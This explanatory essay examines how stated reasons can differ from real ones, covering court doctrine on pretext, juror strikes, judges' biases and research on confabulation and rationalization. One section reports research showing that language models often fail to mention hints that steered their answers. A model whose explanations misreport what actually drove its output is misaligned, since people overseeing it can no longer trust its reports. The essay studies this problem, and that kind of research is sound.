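For decades, challengers rarely got past that shield, but they did in *Department of Commerce v. New York*. Schwartz and Hayes (2019) summarise the case for members of Congress in *The Supreme Court Temporarily Blocks Citizenship Question on the 2020 Census*. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. His only stated reason was that the Department of Justice wanted the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

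Census results determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. According to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, government experts predicted that the citizenship question would put off many immigrants and lead to an undercount of about 6.5 million people.

Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by the four other conservative justices, held that the evidence before Ross made adding the question a reasonable choice. But he also held, joined by the four liberal justices, that Ross had not given his real reason for adding it. Ross had begun trying to add the question about a week after he took office, and nothing showed that he was thinking about the Voting Rights Act then. The Department of Justice did not make its request until December 2017, after Ross's department had gone to great lengths to obtain it. The Christian Science Monitor's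 *Census case* quotes Roberts's conclusion that the sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived".

Roberts argued that judges can't review a decision properly unless the agency discloses its actual reasons. He stressed that the decision itself was not invalid and sent it back so that Ross could explain it honestly. In effect, the Court found that there were justifying reasons for the question but that Ross's stated reason was a pretext.

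Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two others, objected to both the method and the conclusion. He said that judges normally assess the explanation an official gave at the time, and may not overturn a decision just because the official also had unstated reasons. He thought the challengers had not shown enough bad faith to justify looking beyond the official record, and that even if they had, the evidence didn't prove that voting rights "did not factor at all" in the decision. He pointed out that the Court had never struck down an agency's action as pretextual before, and predicted many more such challenges. Justice Samuel Alito, in a separate opinion, denied that judges had authority to ask whether the reasons Ross gave were his only reasons or his real ones.

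Thomas and Roberts applied different standards. Thomas would accept a stated reason if it played some part in the decision, even if the official left other reasons out. Roberts asked whether the stated reason could adequately explain what happened. Thomas had a point, because officials usually have several reasons and a court that demanded all of them could strike down almost anything. But the evidence showed that Ross had done more than leave reasons out. He had presented the request as the origin of the decision, although his own department had sought it after he had started work on the question. He might still have come to value the data for enforcing voting rights, since an official can want a policy first and find a good argument for it later. His account of how the decision began would be false even if he sincerely believed that argument.

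Ross never gave the Court another explanation. The government had said it needed to finalise the form by the end of June, and the Court ruled on 27 June. On 2 July the Department of Justice announced that the census would not include the question.

### How a rejected applicant proves a pretext

Courts investigate employers' reasons much more often than agencies', because employment discrimination law depends on motive. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Few employers admit to discriminating, so applicants usually have to rely on indirect evidence.

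The usual method comes from the Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corporation v. Green*, decided in 1973. Percy Green, a black mechanic and civil rights activist, had lost his job at an aircraft maker and then joined an illegal protest against it. When he applied for a job there again, the company turned him down and cited the protest. The Court set out three steps, which the Supreme Court's *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025) restates:

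1. The applicant produces enough evidence to suggest discrimination. It can be enough that she was qualified for an available job and that the employer rejected her in suspicious circumstances.
2. The employer states a legitimate reason for rejecting her. It doesn't have to prove that this was the real reason.
3. The applicant gets a fair chance to show that the stated reason was a pretext for discrimination.

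Green could try to prove that the company's stated reason was not the real one by showing that it had employed white workers who had behaved similarly. The first step is easy for most applicants, but they bear the burden of proving discrimination throughout. The steps mainly make the employer commit to a reason, so that the applicant has something definite to disprove.

Suppose B sues, claiming that the hiring manager rejected her because she is a woman. B was qualified and the job went to a man, so she would probably get past the first step. The manager replies that A had more experience. B would then want to see the manager's other appointments. If the manager had previously chosen a man over a more experienced woman and justified the choice by his education, the manager would look like the participants in Michael Norton's experiment, who cited whichever qualification the man had more of.

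### What does a false reason prove?

B could also obtain the score sheet and show that the interview, not experience, determined the choice. But this wouldn't prove that the manager discriminated, since employers may lawfully prefer people who interview well.

The Supreme Court faced this problem in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993). A halfway house in Missouri had demoted and then dismissed Melvin Hicks, a black supervisor, saying he had broken its rules. The trial judge didn't believe this explanation. He found that Hicks's superiors had set out to get rid of him, but that Hicks had not shown they did so because of his race rather than for personal reasons. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the judge could rule for the employer, because a judge or jury that disbelieves an employer's reason may infer discrimination but doesn't have to.

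Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that Title VII punishes discrimination, not lying. Justice David Souter replied in dissent that employees would now have to disprove reasons their employers had never given, and that an employer that lied could end up better off than one that told the truth or said nothing.

Some lower courts then demanded extra proof of discrimination even after an employee had discredited the employer's reason. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), a company had dismissed a 57-year-old supervisor and said it was because he kept poor attendance records. The jury disbelieved the company and found that it had dismissed him because of his age, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with the appeals court and held that an employee's initial evidence, together with proof that the stated reason is false, can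 be enough to establish discrimination, because people often lie to cover up something illegal. It would not be enough if, for example, the record conclusively showed that the employer had a different, lawful reason.

A calculation shows how both rulings can be right. Suppose 20 per cent of employers in cases like B's discriminated, and 80 per cent of those gave a false reason. The chance that an employer who gave a false reason discriminated then depends on how often innocent employers also give false reasons, perhaps to be tactful or to hide favouritism.

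| Innocent employers who give a false reason | Chance of discrimination once the reason proves false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 67% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 40% |

In a civil case, B has to show that discrimination is more likely than not. Learning that the reason is false at least doubles the chance of discrimination in all three rows, but raises it above 50 per cent only in the first. Unlike a fixed rule, a jury that knows how people in that workplace behave can judge which row is closest to the truth.

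### When a bad reason was one of several

The three steps suit cases in which either the employer's reason or the employee's accusation is true, but often both are. Fred Doyle, a teacher in Ohio, told a radio station about a school memo on teachers' dress. He had also made obscene gestures to pupils. The school board cited both incidents when it declined to renew his contract, although the US Constitution protected his call to the station.

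In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), the Supreme Court held that Doyle, a teacher, first had to show that his call to a radio station was a motivating factor in the school board's decision not to rehire him. The board could still win if it then proved that it would have made the same decision without the call. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a teacher who was about to lose his job for good reasons could protect it by saying something controversial.

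The Court applied a similar test to sex discrimination in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). An accounting firm had put off making Ann Hopkins a partner. Partners complained that she was harsh with staff, but some of their remarks were about her sex, and one partner suggested "a course at charm school". The Court held that once Hopkins had shown that her sex was a motivating factor, the firm could escape liability only by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Congress changed this rule for Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court later required more of plaintiffs in cases of age discrimination (2009) and retaliation against employees who complain (2013).

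| Type of case | If the unlawful reason counted but didn't change the decision |
|---|---|
| Public employees' free speech | The employer wins if it proves this |
| Sex discrimination, 1989 to 1991 | The employer wins if it proves this |
| Discrimination under Title VII since 1991 | The employer has broken the law, but if it proves this, it doesn't have to pay damages or give the employee the job |
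| Age discrimination and retaliation | The employer wins unless the employee proves that the decision would have been different |

Suppose the hiring manager's score sheet marked B's interview down by one point because she is a woman. Without this, B's total would have been 7.0 instead of 6.6, and A would still have won with 7.4. B would lose her case under the 1989 rule. But the employer has broken the law under the 1991 statute, and a court can order it to change its practices and pay B's legal fees, though not to give her the job. If the manager had marked her down by more than two points, B would have won without the bias, and she could claim the job or compensation.

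Congress thus separated two things that the Court had combined. Bias is enough for a violation if it was a motivating reason, but B gets the full remedy only if it was also a causal factor. In practice, few employers keep score sheets, so an employer that wants to prove it would have made the same decision without the bias usually has to rely on the judgement of the people whose judgement is in question.

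### Doubts about the three steps

In 2025 the Supreme Court removed a requirement that some courts had added to the first McDonnell Douglas step. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman who worked for Ohio's youth prisons, applied for a management post that went to a lesbian woman. Her superiors then demoted her and gave her old job to a gay man. The lower courts agreed that these facts would ordinarily satisfy the first step. But because Ames belonged to a majority group, they also required "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority, such as statistics or evidence that a gay person had made the decisions.

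The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement. It pointed out that Title VII protects "any individual", and said that judges had no authority to set a higher standard for some groups than for others.

The rejected rule in effect assumed that discrimination was less likely in such cases. If 5 per cent of employers in these cases had discriminated, instead of 20 per cent, the chance of discrimination after a false reason would fall from 50 to 17 per cent in the middle row of the table above. The assumption might be accurate in some workplaces, but a judge who applied it to every member of a group would be holding their group membership against them. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) notes that courts may still consider evidence of background circumstances. However, they can't require it only from plaintiffs in one group.

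Thomas agreed with the result but criticized the whole framework. He said that it has no basis in the text of Title VII, draws an artificial line between direct and circumstantial evidence, and handles mixed motives badly. He added that judges devised it for trials without a jury but now mostly use it to decide whether a case should go to trial. He invited lower courts to do without it, since the Supreme Court has never required them to use it for that decision. In late 2025 the Court declined to hear a direct challenge to the framework, over Thomas's dissent.

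According to the Congressional Research Service, other critics worry that judges sort evidence into the three steps and ignore whatever doesn't fit. In B's case, a sexist remark by the manager, the misleading letter and a pattern of appointing men might each look weak alone but be convincing together. This is a good argument against applying the steps mechanically but a weaker one for abolishing them, because the second step requires an employer to give a reason, and without one B would have to guess what to disprove.

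### Reasons for removing a juror

American lawyers can remove a limited number of potential jurors through *peremptory strikes*, which normally require no explanation. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), a prosecutor had used his strikes to remove all four black people from the panel in a black man's trial. The Supreme Court created a procedure much like the one for employers. The defendant presents evidence that suggests discrimination, the prosecutor gives a reason unrelated to race, and the judge decides whether the strike was discriminatory.

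Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the strikes were wrong but doubted that the procedure would work. He wrote that any prosecutor could think of a neutral reason, and that some would sincerely believe reasons that hid their own prejudice, so he wanted to abolish peremptory strikes. The Court made his worry more pressing in *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), where a prosecutor said he had struck a man for his long, unkempt hair and his beard. The Court held that a prosecutor's explanation doesn't have to be persuasive, or even plausible, for the case to reach the third step.

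An experiment by the psychologists Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton supports Marshall. In 2007 they asked students and lawyers to act as prosecutors and choose which of two people to remove from a jury. Participants were more likely to remove the same person if they were told he was black, but they rarely mentioned race when they explained their choice.

In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the Supreme Court relied less on the prosecutor's explanations for rejecting black prospective jurors than on counts of how many he had rejected and comparisons with the white jurors he had accepted. Mississippi had tried Curtis Flowers, a black man, six times for the same four murders, with the same lead prosecutor. State courts overturned his first three convictions, the third because of discrimination in jury selection. The next two juries could not agree, and the sixth convicted him.

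| Evidence | What the Court found |
|---|---|
| Strikes in all six trials | The state struck 41 of the 42 black people it could have struck |
| Strikes in the sixth trial | It struck five of six |
| Questions in the sixth trial | It asked the five black people it struck 145 questions, and the 11 white jurors 12 |

The prosecutor asked each of these black prospective jurors 29 questions on average, and each white juror about one. If each question had a 5 per cent chance of turning up a ground he could cite for removal, 29 questions would give him a 77 per cent chance of finding at least one. That ground may be true, but he might have found one for a white juror too if he had asked as many questions.

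The Court also looked closely at the strike of Carolyn Wright, a black woman. The prosecutor said he had removed her partly because she knew several defence witnesses and had worked at the same shop as Flowers's father. But several white people on the panel also knew many of those involved, and he had not asked them follow-up questions about those connections. He probably would have if the connections had really worried him.

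Thomas dissented again. He pointed out that the furniture shop where the murders took place had once sued Wright over a debt, which would make any prosecutor hesitate to keep her. The majority accepted that the strike might have been permissible in a different context, but held that a defendant doesn't have to find a white juror who matches in every respect. This seems right, because a prosecutor could always name some difference between two jurors. But allowing imperfect matches also makes comparisons less conclusive, and few defendants have six trials' worth of strikes to count. Someone on trial for the first time may have only two or three to point to, which an unbiased prosecutor could easily have made.

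### What moves judges?

The losing party can appeal against a judge's written reasoning but can't question the judge about how she reached her decision, as the Court made clear in the case of the Secretary of Agriculture. Many lawyers think judges have a duty of candour, but courts have no procedure like Batson's to enforce it. Researchers have therefore turned to experiments.

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case before an international war crimes tribunal. The judges received legal briefs on a single, fairly simple point of law. Spamann and Klöhn randomly varied whether an only weakly binding earlier decision favoured the defendant or the prosecution, and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic in ways that had no bearing on the legal question.

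The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, while the defendant's personal characteristics had a large one. Law professors surveyed had predicted that the precedent would matter more. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

The study gives stronger evidence about the defendant than about the precedent. If 16 judges saw each version and about half of them upheld the conviction, the margin of error on the difference would be about 35 percentage points. A precedent could easily have changed one decision in five without the researchers detecting it. Spamann and other colleagues later ran a similar experiment, published in 2021, with 299 judges from seven countries, including China, France and India. They could barely detect any effect of precedent, and estimated that it was smaller than the effect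 of the irrelevant facts about the defendant.

Even so, neither experiment shows that the judges were lying. A judge who disliked the defendant may have found the prosecution's brief more convincing and then honestly reported the arguments that convinced her. Similarly, the students who disliked a teacher thought they were reacting to his accent. John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li, who also ran experiments with real judges, describe how judges use legal techniques to rationalize biased decisions. A fair judge would use the same techniques, so an appeal court that reads only the opinion will find it hard to tell whether the decision was biased.

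The experiments also leave out much of what might restrain a judge. The participants had no colleagues to persuade, no real defendant in front of them, and less than an hour to decide. They also worked with unfamiliar international law, where an ordinary American judge would have less reason to feel bound by an earlier decision.

### Does writing an opinion improve the decision?

Many judges believe that writing out their reasons guards against bad decisions. They say a decision "won't write" when it seemed right until they tried to justify it on paper. Oldfather (2008) asks whether psychology supports this belief in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*. These judges treat justification as part of the decision procedure, as did Silveira, who noted that a judge may have to find acceptable reasons before she can finish deciding.

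Oldfather concludes that they are usually right, and that in most cases writing either improves a decision or makes no difference. But he identifies two ways it can do harm. A judge who has written down one line of analysis may stop seeing the alternatives. And some judgements get worse when people try to put them into words, an effect psychologists call *verbal overshadowing*. In a well-known example, people who had described the face of a robber they saw in a film were later worse at recognising him. Wilson and Schooler's jam experiment had a similar result.

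Oldfather expects the harm mainly in decisions that depend on a complicated set of facts and an overall impression, not on precise legal analysis. Judges often issue no opinion in such cases anyway. For instance, a trial judge ruling on evidence while the jury waits rarely writes anything. Oldfather admits that the psychological experiments involved situations far removed from a courtroom, so this distinction is tentative.

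His conclusion is in tension with the war crimes experiment, in which an irrelevant fact affected judges' decisions even though they gave written reasons. But every judge in that experiment had to give reasons, so it can't show whether judges who gave none would have been more biased. The judges also wrote only a few lines within an hour, which is a poor test of the claim that a full opinion exposes bad arguments.

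A written opinion might also be useful even if writing it does not improve the decision. Other courts need it as a precedent, and it may persuade the public that the court decided legitimately. Oldfather points out that an opinion's purposes can conflict. Writing an opinion could give later courts a clear rule but push the judge towards a worse result in the case before her, because the considerations that should have decided it were hard to express.

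Not all judges write out their reasons. English judges traditionally gave theirs aloud, often with little preparation, and Oldfather thinks American courts came to rely on writing mostly because of practical problems such as the country's size. Rising workloads have since weakened the practice of writing. The federal appeals courts received 3,899 cases in 1960 and 60,661 in 2003. To keep up, they decide more cases with a brief opinion or none, and most judges now edit drafts written by their law clerks, who are usually recent graduates.

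If a clerk writes the opinion, the clerk, rather than the judge, discovers that a result "won't write". The clerk has to find the best argument for the judge's decision, perhaps without knowing what led the judge to it. A conscientious clerk will tell the judge when the argument fails, and the judge may then change her mind. But a skilled clerk may make a weak result look sound, and then the judge never sees the difficulty that writing was supposed to reveal.

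## How should one judge an agent whose stated reasons are incomplete?

A skilled law clerk can write a sound opinion for a judge who ruled against a defendant because she disliked him. A reader might ask whether the ruling was right, whether the opinion supports it, or whether the opinion truthfully reports why the judge made it. An agent can fail any one of these tests and pass the other two.

### Three separate assessments

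Suppose a head teacher has to hire a coach company for a school trip, and the right choice is the company that will in fact carry the pupils more safely.

| What happened | Was the choice right? | Do her stated reasons support it? | Do they report what moved her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She picks the company with the better safety record and says so, but its coach has a fault nobody could have detected | No | Yes | Yes |
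| She picks the safer company because she likes its name, and says so | Yes | No | Yes |
| She picks the safer company because her brother owns it, and cites its safety record | Yes | Yes | No |

When the coach had a hidden fault, she decided sensibly on the evidence she had, but she still chose wrongly by the criterion.

An incomplete account makes it harder to tell whether the reasons support the choice. Suppose a teacher truthfully says that she chose a coach company for its slightly better safety record, but doesn't mention that its coaches can't take one pupil's wheelchair. The safety record counts in favour of her choice, but the omitted fact may count more heavily against it. A parent therefore has to ask what she might have left out as well as whether her stated reason is true.

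The most important assessment depends on what one has to decide. A parent who wants to cancel the booking needs to know whether the head's choice was right. Another head who plans to copy her reasoning needs to know whether the reasons she gave support the choice. The school governors, who must decide whether to let her choose again next year, need to know why she actually made it.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that people often put too much weight on what motivated the decision maker. In its example, an appeal judge asks only whether the reasons in the opinion are sound, even if she suspects that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police. The paper allows an exception if there is evidence that the trial judge took a bribe.

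This exception suggests a limit to their argument. The more an assessor must rely on the agent for the facts, the more the agent's motives matter. An appeal judge normally accepts the trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. If the trial judge took a bribe, that view is unreliable, and good reasoning that starts from it proves little. The school governors would face the same problem if only the head had inspected the coaches.

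Babic and his co-authors write mainly about algorithms, such as those that decide who gets a donated kidney. They imagine one that is easy to understand and fair, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Patients who understood it would trust it less, so an explanation alone isn't enough. But they could object to the rule only if someone had told them how the algorithm worked, which is a good reason to want an explanation as well as a justification.

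### Blame for the account

An agent may deserve blame for her choice, for her account of it, for both or for neither. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes a company director whose unconscious bias leads her to hire Tim instead of Arya. The director says that Tim was more confident and had more relevant experience, although Arya matched him on both. The director is confabulating, which means that she gives a false explanation without intending to deceive anyone.

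How much we should blame the director for not knowing better depends on why she didn't know. Bortolotti distinguishes several possibilities. The director may never have heard of such biases. She may have heard of them but think it implausible that they explain choices like hers. Or she may have learned about them at a training workshop and refused to believe that they affect her, because she believes she treats people equally. She deserves little blame if she had never heard of them and much more if she dismissed what the workshop taught her. But Arya lost the job unfairly in every case, so the company should reconsider her application even if no one is to blame.

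One should check what someone meant before accusing her of confabulating. Bortolotti imagines three shoppers in the stocking experiment who each choose the right-hand pair and say that it was the brightest. Sylvia chose it because she believed it was the brightest, so her explanation is accurate. Roberto chose it because of its position, so his explanation is sincere but wrong. Swati thought she was being asked for a good reason to choose the pair, and never meant to describe how she had decided.

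If a director knew that she had rejected Arya because of Arya's race but cited experience instead, she would be using a pretext. She would deliberately prevent Arya from challenging the real reason. She would also give everyone else grounds to doubt her other explanations.

Leaving something out is often less serious than lying, but not always. Suppose a surgeon recommends an implant and truthfully describes its benefits, but doesn't mention that the manufacturer pays him. His patient might have asked for a second opinion if she had known. This is much worse than a guest pretending to have a headache, although the guest lied and the surgeon didn't. The main questions about an omission are whether the speaker could expect it to mislead, what the listener stood to lose, and whether the speaker had a good reason for it, such as a promise of confidentiality. A speaker with such a reason can usually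 avoid misleading anyone by saying she had other reasons she can't discuss.

### When several reasons would each have been enough

The counterfactual test, which changes one factor at a time, is a direct way to check whether a stated reason made a difference. But it can mislead when more than one factor would have been enough on its own, as with the couple who bought a flat that was both cheap and near a school.

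Suppose an investor rejects any company whose problems add up to at least 10 points. She gives one company 10 points for slow sales, 12 for an inexperienced manager and 3 for a missing product feature, a total of 25.

| Problems fixed | Points left | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 15 | Reject |
| Manager | 13 | Reject |
| Feature | 22 | Reject |
| Sales and feature | 12 | Reject |
| Manager and feature | 10 | Reject |
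| Sales and manager | 3 | Invest |
| All three | 0 | Invest |

If we test the problems one at a time, none of them seems to matter, and she appears to have rejected the company for no reason. We have to change two at once to see that the sales and the manager were each enough for a rejection. The feature makes no difference in any combination. If she tells the company only about its sales, she has given a real reason, but the company would gain nothing by fixing sales alone.

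Three problems can occur in eight combinations, and ten can occur in 1,024, so nobody could test them all on a busy investor. Nobody can rerun a decision she has already made, either. The company can ask what she would have done if its sales had been better, but her answer would be a prediction about herself and might be no more accurate than her original explanation.

In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) offer two counterfactual questions for detecting rationalization. They define the term more narrowly than this reference does. In their sense, a person rationalizes when something that is poor evidence for a conclusion, such as self-interest, leads her to favour that conclusion and then biases her search for a justification.

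In one example, Dana buys a newspaper and receives a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She tells herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that this one has sold her wet ones, and that almost everyone keeps extra change. She would probably have been just as confident without these justifications, because she would have looked for others. But she wouldn't have found them good enough if she hadn't wanted the money, because she would have thought it plainly wrong for anyone else to keep it.

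Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that neither answer is conclusive. A biased person may give up her conclusion if she can't find a plausible excuse for it, or may happen to find an argument so good that an unbiased person would accept it too. Someone with two good proofs of a theorem would stay just as confident if she lost one, but she isn't rationalizing.

### Refuting a reason that made no difference

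In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, considers what happens when someone answers an objection that was never the real obstacle. He says that people who dismiss his more unusual ideas sometimes give his lack of a PhD as their reason. He suspects that they reject an idea at once because it sounds like science fiction, and only then look for a justification. If he had a PhD, they would ask for a professorship. He uses "true reason" to mean whatever decided the matter at the moment of rejection, even if a better reason was available.

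Yudkowsky cites Eric Drexler, an early advocate of nanotechnology, whose critics told him to work out the technical details and come back with a PhD. Drexler spent six years doing both, but Yudkowsky never heard that any of the critics changed their minds.

This anecdote comes from someone with a similar grievance, and it has another explanation. The critics may have considered a PhD necessary but not sufficient, in which case their objection was sincere and Drexler had met only one of their conditions. Similarly, the investor above sincerely objected to the company's sales, but she would reject the company again even after its sales improved.

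Either way, before building the missing feature, the company would do well to ask the investor whether she would invest if it were ready by March. If she replies with another condition, the feature probably wasn't what stopped her. Suppose the feature would cost £50,000 to build and the investment would be worth £400,000 to the company. Building the feature to win the investment makes sense only if there is more than a one in eight chance that it will change her mind.

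When someone gives a simple reason for an objection, Yudkowsky suggests asking politely whether that is the real reason or whether the objection comes from an intuition or professional experience. He would leave people to examine more embarrassing motives for themselves, such as fear of having made a mistake, because conversations deteriorate quickly when people psychoanalyse each other.

His earlier essay *The Bottom Line* (2007) describes two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A "clever arguer" sells his services to whichever owner pays more. He first writes at the bottom of a page that this owner's box contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign that supports this. These arguments can't affect the conclusion, because he has already written it. The bottom line is evidence of who paid him. It would be evidence about the diamond if a curious person had examined all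 the signs before writing it.

The same can happen within one person. In the essay's example, a driver whose brakes squeal doesn't want to pay for repairs, so he looks for reasons to think the car is fine. He decides by his rule of never repairing anything expensive, so if a friend refutes one of his reasons, he will look for another and keep driving with the same brakes.

The arguments may still be useful to a listener. In the reply *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, the pseudonymous writer dkl9 (2023) points out that it is often hard to make a convincing case for something false. Suppose the arguer could make a convincing case 80 per cent of the time if his client's box held the diamond and 40 per cent of the time if it didn't. If the two boxes were equally likely to hold it at first, a convincing case raises the probability for his client's box from 50 to 67 per cent. This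 is compatible with Yudkowsky's point about the bottom line, because the listener learns from how good the case is, not from the conclusion the arguer was paid to reach.

Refuting a reason that made no difference to a decision can also change other people's minds about it. If the head teacher's safety figures turn out to be wrong, she may still want to hire her brother's company, but parents who accepted her choice because of those figures no longer have grounds to accept it.

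Yudkowsky meant the essay as a warning about one's own thinking. He cautions against using it to dismiss opponents, because a biased person who says the sun is shining is probably still right.

### Why a pattern can reveal more than an explanation

A single choice often fits both a good reason and a bad one. Suppose an employer has to choose between a man with more education and a woman with more experience. He picks the man and cites his education. Before this, we thought there was a 0.3 probability that the employer was biased in favour of men. A biased employer would pick the man with probability 0.9. A fair one would do so with probability 0.5, because fair employers disagree about which qualification matters more. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he is biased is now

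(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.27 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.44.

His explanation adds almost nothing to this, because a fair employer who picked the man would probably also cite education.

For the next vacancy, the man has more experience and the woman has more education. The employer picks the man again and cites experience. Suppose a biased employer would pick the man both times with probability 0.8 and a fair one with probability 0.2. The probability of bias is now

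(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

The second choice is informative partly because the qualifications were reversed. The figures above imply that a fair employer who valued education more in the first case would do so again 60 per cent of the time, and so pick the woman in the second. If the man had again had more education, a fair employer would have picked him both times with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

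| Evidence | Probability if biased | Probability if fair | Probability of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.30 |
| He picks the man once | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| He picks the man twice, with the same qualifications | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| He picks the man twice, with the qualifications reversed | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |

The employer's two explanations show that he changed his standard and that each standard favoured a man. But he may have had a good reason to change it. If one job was in a laboratory and the other on a building site, a fair employer might well want education for the first and experience for the second. If that raises the probability that a fair employer would show this pattern from 0.2 to 0.4, the probability of bias falls to 0.46. An employer can avoid this uncertainty by writing down how much each qualification will count before seeing the applications.

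Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a 2002 experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner that found a reversal like the one in Michael Norton's hiring experiment. Participants assessed university applicants who had either good school results and mediocre admission test scores, or the reverse. When an applicant was black, participants who had scored high on a measure of racial prejudice tended to say that whichever of the two was weaker mattered more. This is strong evidence of bias in the group, but it doesn't show which participants were biased, since some people sincerely believe that test scores matter more.

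### Repeating a decision with one thing changed

Researchers can give a language model the same question twice, changing only one detail. Turpin and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They steered the models towards wrong answers, for instance by making "A" the correct answer to every sample question in the prompt. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned what had steered them.

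In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions for models that write out their reasoning before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) obtained better results with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained the models to choose between options such as flats by giving randomly chosen weights to the options' features. The training examples never stated these weights, but the models could then report them with moderate accuracy, and further training made the reports more accurate.

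These results are compatible, because a model might report the weights it gives to listed features but not mention a hint. Similarly, people can describe how they weighed a flat's size but overlook the effect of an item's position on a table. The figures may not apply to current models, which are much more capable than those tested.

### Learning from one's own behaviour

A false account of a past choice may still be useful. Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that people learn from their own actions by working out which beliefs and desires would have made those actions rational, and then adopting them. He calls this a "useful fiction".

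In Cushman's view, evolution has built information into our instincts, as culture has into social norms and experience into habits, and rationalization makes that information available for reasoning. For example, an infant crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the infant then concludes that it pulled back because it believed heights were dangerous, it is wrong about the cause, but its new belief that heights are dangerous is true and will be useful later.

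He also gives the example of Fijian women who avoid certain seafood during pregnancy because it is taboo. Most of it is toxic and especially risky for a fetus, though few of the women know exactly why. A woman who concludes that the seafood is dangerous can work out that she shouldn't feed it to her baby either. But the taboo also covers some harmless species, so some of her new beliefs will be false.

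There is good evidence that people's choices can change their preferences. In experiments Cushman cites, people chose between two items they valued about equally, such as a toaster and a radio. Afterwards they valued the chosen item more and were more likely to choose it again. Preferences shifted in the same way when researchers tricked people into believing they had chosen a holiday in Greece rather than Thailand, or the reverse.

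Cushman's argument holds only if the action came from a process that is usually right. He acknowledges that rationalizing a mere mistake makes things worse. Someone who wants a biscuit from the kitchen but absent-mindedly walks into the living room would gain nothing by deciding that the biscuits must be there. Similarly, if Bortolotti's director concludes from her own choice that Tim was more confident than Arya, she turns a prejudice into a false belief about Arya. Even an instinct that helped our ancestors survive can be unfair or out of date, as a fear of strangers might be.

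Other researchers commented on Cushman's article. One commentary argues that he goes too far in claiming that rationalization is mostly right on average. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, questions how well researchers have established the phenomenon. Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020), in *The rationale of rationalization*, broadly accept the idea of a useful fiction but find Cushman unclear about whether beliefs and desires are real. If they are only convenient descriptions of behaviour, it is harder to say what makes the infant's account false.

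### Living up to an invented reason

Bortolotti argues that confabulation also helps people see themselves as competent and consistent, which can motivate them to keep pursuing their goals. She cites research in which graduates looking for work did better if they played down how much their preferences had changed. An explanation also gives other people something to discuss and correct, whereas "I just picked one" tends to end the conversation.

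Much of this evidence concerns confidence and consistency in general, so it doesn't show that false explanations have these effects. Bortolotti concedes that an accurate explanation would represent the world better, and that some confabulations do more harm than others. She imagines another shopper, Freya, who chooses a nightgown because of its position but says she chose it because it was softer. It really is softer, so she is wrong only about her reason. Roberto, who said his stockings were the brightest when all the pairs were identical, is wrong about the stockings as well as his reason.

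An invented reason can also shape later choices, as a court's stated reasons do. If the director says she values experience, she may start to give it more weight, and her colleagues can object when she doesn't. Some of Cushman's commentators suggest that rationalization evolved largely because it makes people more predictable and therefore better partners.

But consistency helps only if the standard is good. The director chose "confidence" because it seemed to favour Tim. If interviewers tend to see men like Tim as more confident, holding her to that standard will repeat the bias in her later appointments and make it look like a policy. Her later consistency also does nothing for Arya.

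### How rationalization damages argument

Schwitzgebel and Ellis think that rationalization hinders the search for truth more than it helps. It makes people overconfident, because they look for evidence on one side and judge it leniently. It also makes criticism less effective. A critic can normally show either that a person's conclusion is false or that her grounds for it are weak. But if the person hides her real grounds, even from herself, neither she nor her critics can examine them.

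Schwitzgebel and Ellis consider the reply that a community may benefit from stubborn advocates of unpopular views, as long as others reject their bad arguments. They doubt that this works well in philosophy, where arguments are hard to evaluate and many people may share the same bias. Expertise doesn't seem to help much. In experiments by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, the order of the moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgements as much as other people's. The philosophers were also at least as likely as other people to endorse general principles that made those judgements look reasonable.

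People who start out biased can stop rationalizing. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe people who accept a conclusion for bad reasons and later find good ones, which become their actual grounds. One way to check whether this has happened is to ask what would change their minds now. If they would give up the conclusion if the new grounds were refuted, it no longer matters much how they first arrived at it.

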